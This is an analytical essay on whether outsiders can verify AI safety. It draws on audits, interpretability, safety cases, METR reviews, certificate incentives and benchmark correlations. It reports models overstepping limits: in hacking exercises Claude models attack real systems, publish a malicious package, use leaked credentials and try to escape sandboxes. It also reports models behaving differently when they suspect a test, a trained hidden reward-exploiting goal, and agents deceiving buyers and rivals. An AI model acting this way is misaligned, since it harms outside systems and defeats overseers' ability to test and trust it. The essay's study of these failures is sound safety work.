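People used to check a model for misbehaviour by talking to it and reading its answers, which is slow. Petri, a tool Anthropic has released publicly, automates most of this work. One model tries to get another to deceive, flatter, commit sabotage or help with misuse, and a third scores the result. A developer can repeat the audit after each change in training.

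Anthropic's Jan Leike said of these audits that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", though he added that the metric is not perfect. His team can test changes and keep those that improve the score. The misalignment scores that Rinehart cites as a success of competition fell during 2025 while models became more capable, so the audits were at least compatible with rapid progress.

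Events in 2026 showed how much an audit can miss. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model appeared to be its best-aligned release so far. The company later trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward giving up when a task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and the score was about as good as Mythos Preview's. Staff also found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

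Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. The company had built both versions, knew exactly how they differed and could test them as much as it liked, but it could not tell that one was much safer. A hospital comparing two companies' systems has far less information.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during its own hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model was told that it had no internet access and was asked to find a secret on a fictional company's machine, but a configuration error had left the model online.

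Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious software package in the public repository that most Python programmers rely on. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. The damage could easily have been worse, but the repository removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

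A realistic test of an AI agent needs an environment where the agent could do harm, or one that looks that way. Developers run these tests without the usual safeguards because they want to know what the model itself can and will do. On the day of the first disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison called such testing "a spectacularly risky business" (Willison, 2026). Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it is not a complete answer because a sealed environment is less realistic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

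Finding out what had happened also took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have got online. That search found three incidents but missed a batch of records containing the fourth. The company then scanned 481 million records of many kinds and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found nothing else as serious.

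The runs behind the incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a new alignment review that Anthropic carries out before it lets its staff use a model widely as an agent. The review takes 24 hours, less than the longest of those runs.

The audits before release gave no warning because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Once it knew what to look for, it built a simulated version and ran it 150 times on each model. It also tested whether models would try to escape a closed environment when they could not finish a coding task inside it.

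| Model | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

So a tendency that the earlier audits had missed was now easy to see. But the first three incidents involved only six of roughly 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 caused severe harm in four out of five runs of the new exercise. These figures cover different mixtures of models and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. They do illustrate that a failure rate depends on the situations tested as well as on the system, and that a system with a very low average failure rate can still fail often in a situation nobody tested.

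Ranking the models is harder than spotting the outlier. Sonnet 5 looks safest by one measure and Mythos 5.1 by the other. With 150 runs each, the two-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise could easily be chance. A tester would need about 8,500 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, which is affordable if the runs are short and simulated. Anthropic warns that the percentages are probably too high, because its auditor model works hard to provoke bad behaviour. It also says it doesn't know how often such situations come up in ordinary use.

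### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, makes all these percentages harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. During Anthropic's audits in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity connected with evaluation awareness, the model behaved somewhat worse. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, puts this work first among the studies that influenced him.

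Mythos 5's answers also seem to have depended on whether its operators would see them. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and asked the model whether it was doing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect.

In the simulated hacking exercise, however, suspecting a test made models behave worse. Every model that did something severely harmful had first written that some part of the situation was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the rest, it took the computers to be real but assumed that the people were bots or actors. Mythos 5 was right that nothing was at stake, but that is a weak reason to discount the 82%, because in July's incident it had written much the same thing about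 the real internet.

Anthropic tried to find out how honest that mistake was. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic replayed a crucial moment with stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It dropped that plan entirely only when its input explicitly stated that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

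In July, Anthropic said the model attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to reach this view of a single run, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

Much of this work relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may therefore recognise that it is being tested without mentioning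 this in its written reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability might avoid this problem because it examines a model's internal activity rather than relying on what the model writes. Researchers can test how well it works with a blind audit, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it.

Anthropic published such an experiment in 2025. It trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that graded the model's answers, and four teams audited the model. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the goal, and interpretability tools helped. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer can, and did not find it.

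This is encouraging for a regulator with full access, but much less so for a buyer. The experiment was also very small. If the four teams are treated as independent trials, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%. So the result is too imprecise to show whether the test would catch 80% of dangerous systems or 20%, and the calculation above depends heavily on that rate. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor facing a new model doesn't know that and has to decide when to stop looking.

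Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a more convenient tool. It translates activations, the long lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, into ordinary text. Anthropic used it to study the Mythos 5 incident, along with a second tool that measures how closely an activation matches particular words. The results weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure of what it wrote than it appeared. Anthropic could not conclude more because the translations can be made up, and its researchers still trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, since they have more experience interpreting them.

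Lindsey's December update gives Anthropic's general view. Fully explaining how a neural network works has proved difficult, so his team has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The team there also gave up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal and chose problems where it could measure progress.

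Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated ideas in the same neurons. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, about 90% of the neuron responses he examined had one main function and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

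Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, inspecting a model could become much cheaper. But an inspector who can name nearly every part would still have to work out what the parts do together over a 30-hour task, and could miss harm that arises only from their combination.

### Safety cases and outside reviewers

None of these methods is conclusive alone, so developers combine them in safety cases. To make a useful case, they have to define the system and the use it covers, list the ways serious harm could occur, and argue that each is unlikely or that something would stop it. They also have to give evidence for every step and acknowledge what could make the argument wrong.

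Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to this. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment which is both unknown and present in every situation is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the last claim with four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately made training go wrong, the way these models were trained, and the results of their alignment assessment. Anthropic also admits that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

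Four arguments are much stronger than one only if they don't share a weakness. If two arguments are each wrong one time in five and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only one time in 25. But they can both be wrong as often as one time in five if they depend on the same audits and the model behaves well whenever it detects an audit. Readers of the case have to judge which situation is closer to the truth, usually without seeing the audits.

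Checking alignment is a job for outside reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's reports, beginning with a pilot on the risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave METR both the public version and an unredacted version.

Anthropic's report of February 2026 concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May, METR reviewed the report and found its evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such work, and because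 the model had been out for a while without anyone reporting that it could. Part of the evidence was therefore available only after release.

METR's most thorough review, which ended in the autumn, examined the pace of AI research inside Anthropic. Rivals and governments would need to know that pace before they could trust a promise to slow down. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

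The work comes to roughly half a year for one person. Even at a salary of $500,000, that is about $265,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. Confidentiality was a bigger obstacle than money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely but explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

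This is a respectable reason, perhaps even a safety reason, and a cheaper test would not remove it. It also means that although METR was convinced to a degree, everyone else has to trust METR. The agreement at least allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

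Outside access revealed information that the public could not have known. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

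Both parties cooperated here, and reviewing an unwilling company would be much harder. After the 2025 pilot, METR said its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

### What outsiders can check, and at what price

Some checks have become cheap. Anthropic pays members of the public to find ways past its filters against biological and chemical weapons. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an automated system by January 2027 that could match everything hundreds of these participants could find together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing the system with public contests on its biological filters that ran from April to September. An outside body with a similar tool could test every company's filters each time a model changed.

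The table sorts the main properties by what a check would take at the end of 2026.

| | Property | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Everyday reliability, such as how often a system invents citations | Thousands of short questions |
| Cheap | Whether filters stop known kinds of attack | Automated attacks |
| Cheap | How a system behaves in a situation that testers can describe and simulate | A few hundred automated runs |
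| Costly | Whether a system would really help someone make a biological weapon | A long laboratory trial, whose results may be unclear |
| Costly | Whether it keeps to its limits in long tasks with real tools | Runs of many hours, in surroundings both realistic and secure |
| Costly | How fast a company is improving its own models | Weeks of inside access, and the company's secrets |
| Nobody can do it | Whether it has a harmful tendency that no one has thought of | |
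| Nobody can do it | What it would do with a real chance to take control | |
| Nobody can do it | Whether a system too capable for people to follow is aligned | |

Premise 4 is therefore true of a growing list of particular faults. The Mythos 5 episode suggests how the list grows. A company overlooks a tendency, something goes wrong, and within two months there is a test that any developer could copy for very little money. In the first section's inequality, q rises and C falls for that fault. Wildavsky's trial and correction works in these cases, provided the world can recover from the first failure.

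Premise 4 is not yet true for alignment as a whole, and it isn't clear that money would make it true. A certificate issued today could list many tests that a system had passed, with rough error rates for some of them, but it could not give an error rate for the claim that the system is aligned, because nobody knows what share of misaligned systems would pass the same tests.

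## When only part of safety can be checked

A certificate that covers only some of the ways an AI system can fail may not be better than none, because developers who want it will work on what it covers and may take the time from everything else. Premise 5 sets this worry aside by assuming that the safety outsiders can check is the safety that matters.

### Paying for the task that can be measured

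Economists know this problem from employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether schools should tie teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, tried to improve her rating by giving her pupils answers to the statewide test.

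In the model, an employee divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer can't measure at all. Let B₁ and B₂ be what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. Let C₂₂ be how quickly task 2 gets harder as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ how much harder it gets when the employee does more of task 1. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for each unit of task 1 is

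bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 10. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay a bonus of 10. If they compete for the same energy and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best bonus is 5, because a bigger one would draw too much effort away from task 2. If doing task 1 makes task 2 easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more than 10.

Sometimes an employer does best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the owner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. This works because the model assumes that people will do some work willingly, and will divide it as the employer asks when no task pays extra.

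AI developers are in a different position because customers and investors already pay them generously for capability and speed. If nobody rewarded the checkable part of safety, developers would not balance their effort across all safety work, and might do less of every kind. The result is therefore a reason for caution about partial certificates, not a general case against them. Whether a certificate improves safety depends largely on which work a developer gives up to earn it.

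### The same certificate with three outcomes

Suppose an AI system can fail in visible ways, which a certificate covers, and in hidden ways, which it doesn't. Each kind of failure starts with a 10% risk, and each unit of effort lowers one of the two risks by one percentage point. For simplicity, the total risk is their sum. With no certificate available, a developer with eight units of effort splits them evenly between the two. Then customers start paying extra for certified systems.

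| What the developer does | Visible risk | Hidden risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits eight units evenly, with no certificate | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Puts all eight units into visible safety | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Does the same, but releases once visible risk is down to 4% | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Keeps four units on hidden safety and takes four more from work on speed | 2% | 6% | 8% |

When all eight units go into visible safety, visible risk falls by two-thirds and total risk stays the same. The certificate is accurate about visible risk, but customers who read it as a measure of overall safety are wrong.

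Total risk rises if the certificate also leads the developer to release earlier. Suppose the developer does one unit of safety work a month, and customers used to wait until it had done eight months of work. If customers now accept a certificate that requires a visible risk of 4%, the developer can earn it in six months and release two months earlier, with a total risk of 14%.

The certificate works as its supporters hope only if developers take the extra effort for visible safety from speed. A developer that moves four units from speed to visible safety cuts its total risk to 8%. But its certificate would look the same as that of a developer that had abandoned hidden safety, since both have a visible risk of 2%.

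The example assumes that every unit of effort removes the same amount of risk, which favors the certificate. In practice, the first fixes are usually the easiest. If each unit instead removes a fifth of the remaining risk, splitting effort evenly leaves a total risk of 8.2%, while putting it all into visible safety leaves 11.7%. The certificate then makes the system more dangerous even without an earlier release, much as New York's report cards on surgeons left the sickest heart patients worse off.

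### Problems that hold up a release

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes the argument about early release for safety research as a whole. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible otherwise. They are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while they can see an unsolved problem. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

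Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even make one more likely, much as capabilities work does. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait until someone solves it. The value of a project can also change suddenly, so a researcher who makes an illegible problem legible should consider moving on to another illegible one.

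For most companies, the most legible problems include a model that helps terrorists or says it wants humanity to die out. Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, reasoning that most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them, but later published a list. The discussion under the essay extends the argument to political campaigns. If campaigners persuade the public to hold AI back because it might seize power, and someone then solves that problem, the public will see no reason to keep waiting, even if other dangers remain.

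The argument holds only if leaders delay releases over safety concerns, and several of Dai's readers doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make leaders release a system even with clear evidence of a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third thought Anthropic would never delay a model because the document that sets out its intended character was mediocre. If so, improving that document would make the model safer without bringing its release forward.

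Dai answered by narrowing the claim to problems that are likely to delay a release in practice. That seems right, but the narrower claim leaves out a lot of safety research. The objection is also a problem for anyone who hopes that verification will ease race pressure. If leaders release systems whatever faults they can see, neither finding nor fixing those faults will affect when they do so. Aschenbrenner's and Dai's versions of the argument both depend on people refusing a system that looks dangerous.

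Other readers objected that legibility comes in degrees. Alignment researchers may understand a problem that company leaders have barely heard of, and work on a half-understood problem often makes it clearer to everyone. Even failed work can help, because if researchers repeatedly fail to stop people from tricking models into giving harmful answers, their record is an argument for caution. The best time to work on a problem may also be after it becomes visible, when researchers can run experiments instead of guessing.

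Solving a visible problem may also help solve a hidden one, a defence Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback. People who have aligned today's models will have some of the knowledge and skill needed to try aligning systems more capable than their supervisors. Dai would ask whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on. In the example, suppose each unit spent on visible safety also reduces the hidden risk by half a percentage point. An even split then leaves a total risk of 10%, while putting everything into visible safety leaves 8%, so the certificate helps.

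John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worries that the methods people use on visible problems often make the hidden ones worse. He isn't much concerned that progress on visible problems will give people false confidence, and he distrusts arguments that condemn an improvement because others may react badly to it. His main example of methods making hidden problems worse is also training on human feedback. This probably happens because people can reward only what they notice, so a model that hides a mistake gets a better rating than one that admits it. If each unit spent on visible safety adds half a point to the hidden risk, the remaining risk is 14% with an even split and 16% if everything goes into visible safety.

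Christiano and Wentworth therefore have an empirical disagreement about how this training affects failures that people don't notice. The effect could differ between methods and change as models become more capable, and better tests of visible behaviour won't reveal it.

### What an audience notices

A common reply to Aschenbrenner is that the market rewards companies for fixing what customers notice. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in early 2023, the company had an obvious commercial reason to stop it, but much less reason to look for hidden faults in later models. A company that has fixed a series of embarrassing faults may also come to trust its methods too much and use them on systems where they no longer work.

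Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that he relies more on officials than on customers, and that officials can demand evidence about deception that no customer would think to ask for. But if officials accept the best tests available today, companies will concentrate on passing those, and officials will have the same problem as customers, though with stricter tests.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when language models compete for an audience that can't check what they write. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all the people, using a different life story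 for each.

El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked their messages on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for each job. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
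|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, the original model's output didn't mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained model's output included a made-up claim that it was silicone. The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

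Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report in their abstract 188.6% more disinformation on social media, or about three more false posts in every hundred. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. Qwen made misrepresentations in about four more sales pitches per thousand and won only half a percentage point more contests, so deception can't have won it many customers.

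The pattern also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, the trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism again increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou describe their result as a race to the bottom, but it fits the reversed explanation just as well. The audience could not look anything up, and El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabricated claims. The experiment shows that competition favours persuasive messages when nobody can verify them, but it did not test what competition would favour if somebody could.

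*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* comes closer to testing that. In this 2026 simulation of online markets, AI sellers who risked only their reputations deceived buyers about equally often under every kind of financial pressure. When the sellers also had warrants to back their claims, deception fell almost to zero among those facing higher platform fees or heavy debts, but stayed about as common in a price war. A price war is the most like a race of the three pressures, so this is some evidence against premise 6, though it comes from simulated sellers.

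Deception doesn't always bring an advantage. In the bidding contests in *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that couldn't learn from earlier rounds deceived more when explicitly allowed to, but they didn't win more often.

Newer models also mislead their competitors when nobody has trained them to win an audience. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 20 simulated years in which AI agents ran rival vending machines and emailed one another. The 13 models came from leading developers. They were told to make a profit, and their instructions did not mention honesty or collusion. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned. About two-thirds of those contained false factual claims, and about a fifth proposed or hinted at collusion. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email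 from a rival was more likely to send one back. The most profitable models did not misbehave consistently more or less than the others.

The study had no comparison group of agents that weren't competing, so it can't show how much of this behavior competition caused. Many of the false claims may also have been honest mistakes, since the agents' reasoning confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of the 218 misaligned emails for which it was available.

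The senders of the emails made 137 false claims about payments, and an inspector with access to their bank records could easily expose every one. Another 69 emails looked fine on the surface, but the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. If customers dropped agents whose statements contradicted the bank records, the agents behind those 69 emails would keep their customers.

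### Safety scores that follow capability

A certificate can also measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether well-known safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and calculated the single capability score that best captured the differences between the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are the same, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

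| Safety benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
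| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer that wanted better results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA could get them by training a larger model, which it probably wanted to do anyway. If customers treated those scores as proof of safety, they would reward the developer for racing. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on one part of a bias test as a safety measure. That part had a 77% correlation with capability, and the test's makers had included it only for comparison.

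A safety property can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that stops repeating medical myths is safer for patients, however it learned to stop. But if the improvement comes with capability anyway, certifying it gives developers no further reason to be careful and doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a hasty one with more compute.

Sometimes a different formula solves the problem. Two common measures test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with the models' accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. The other measure doesn't, and its correlation was 20.1%.

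The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and later studies have found that many safety benchmarks don't agree with one another either. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to test the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, perhaps because concepts such as bias have several aspects and each benchmark covers a different one. The accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias test, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

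Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among safety tests for AI agents. In one test, R-Judge, a model has to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. The main score depends on the share of unsafe records the model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all of them could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent.

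The smallest Llama model in the study came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. A customer might choose it as the safest model or avoid it, depending on which score they used. Its good result on AgentHarm may not reflect caution, because a less competent agent also completes less of a harmful task. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that, conversely, GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help to design weapons.

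### How much of the risk a test must cover

A test doesn't have to cover everything to be useful. Let c be the share of the total risk that it covers before developers start competing on it. Suppose competition then cuts the covered risk by a fraction a and raises the uncovered risk by a fraction b. The total falls when

a × c > b × (1 − c), so c must be greater than b/(a + b)

The test in the earlier example covers half of the risk, because the visible and hidden risks start at the same level. The table shows what share of the risk the test would need to cover for competition on test results to lower the total risk.

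| What the developer does to earn the certificate | Fall in covered risk (a) | Rise in uncovered risk (b) | Share the test must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes four units from speed | 67% | 0% | Any |
| Takes two units from speed and two from hidden safety | 67% | 33% | More than 33% |
| Takes four units from hidden safety | 67% | 67% | More than 50% |
| Takes four from hidden safety and releases two months early | 33% | 67% | More than 67% |
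| Takes four from hidden safety, when the first fixes are the easiest | 59% | 144% | More than 71% |

If work on visible safety also reduces the hidden risk, as Christiano expects, b can be negative and even a narrow test helps. If Wentworth is right, b is larger than in the table, and the test has to cover more to help.

The shares are shares of harm, not of the number of failures. Suppose a hidden failure does ten times as much damage as a visible one. The test in the example then covers only 9% of the expected harm (6 out of 66). If the developer moves all its effort to visible safety, the visible risk still falls by two-thirds, but the total expected harm rises from 66 to 102. A market that is very good at removing invented citations could therefore become more dangerous if that work took effort away from preventing catastrophes.

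No one can calculate c for a frontier AI system, because the uncovered part includes failures that nobody has thought of. An evaluator could more easily learn something about b by keeping a second set of tests that don't count towards the certificate and that developers never see. If a company's certified results improved from one model to the next while its results on the secret tests got worse, it would probably be moving effort to the certified tests rather than adding effort overall. The secret tests would also miss any failures their designers hadn't imagined.

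Evaluators can also make b smaller. Suppose an evaluator can afford only one of two expensive tests for each new model. If it announces its choice in advance, the developer will prepare only for that test, but if it chooses by coin toss after the developer has finished, the developer has to prepare for both. If the first fixes are the easiest, the developer does best to split its effort evenly, which leaves a total risk of 8.2% instead of 11.7%. This could work for dangers that are expensive to test, such as an agent's behaviour over a 30-hour task, but not for dangers that nobody can test.

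Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks an employer can measure to one employee, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, on a fixed salary. In AI, companies could compete for the certificate while salaried researchers at a public institute looked for failures it didn't cover. Whenever the researchers found one and built a test for it, c would rise. Dai would presumably approve, since the researchers' job would be to make hidden problems legible. But they would need to study the companies' newest models, and failures they hadn't yet found still wouldn't delay a release.

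An employer can also encourage a task it can't measure by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. For an AI developer, the most rewarding competing task is usually moving quickly. A rule that limited how much a developer could gain by being early would therefore encourage safety work, even if no inspector could ever check that work.

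## What the AI market has rewarded so far

Premises 1 and 3 are that buyers would choose the safer AI system if they could identify it, and that developers cut corners because buyers can't. AI companies now sell enough for us to test both premises against what buyers and developers have done. The most useful cases are those where outsiders could see a safety property, since buyers could then act on it and rivals could copy it.

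### Models that admit they don't know

Checking how often a model makes up answers is cheap. A made-up answer mostly hurts the person who asked, so avoiding such answers is a form of private safety, the kind buyers have most reason to pay for.

If a test rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, developers do best to train models that always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests and compares AI models, therefore deducts marks for wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, its test of 6,000 factual questions. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

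The table compares this rate with the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, including AA-Omniscience. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The other figures, from October, come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026).

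| Model | Guessing rate | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 50% | 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | about 62 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall in November despite its high guessing rate, while Argon, which hardly ever guessed, ranked well below it. The Index covers only what one firm chose to test and doesn't measure what customers buy, but it still gives developers some reason to reduce guessing. The AA-Omniscience score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies that Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. If it had admitted ignorance instead of giving those wrong answers, its score on the test would have risen by 17 points. If all nine tests count equally, that would have added about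 two points to its Index score, enough to overtake Carbon in October.

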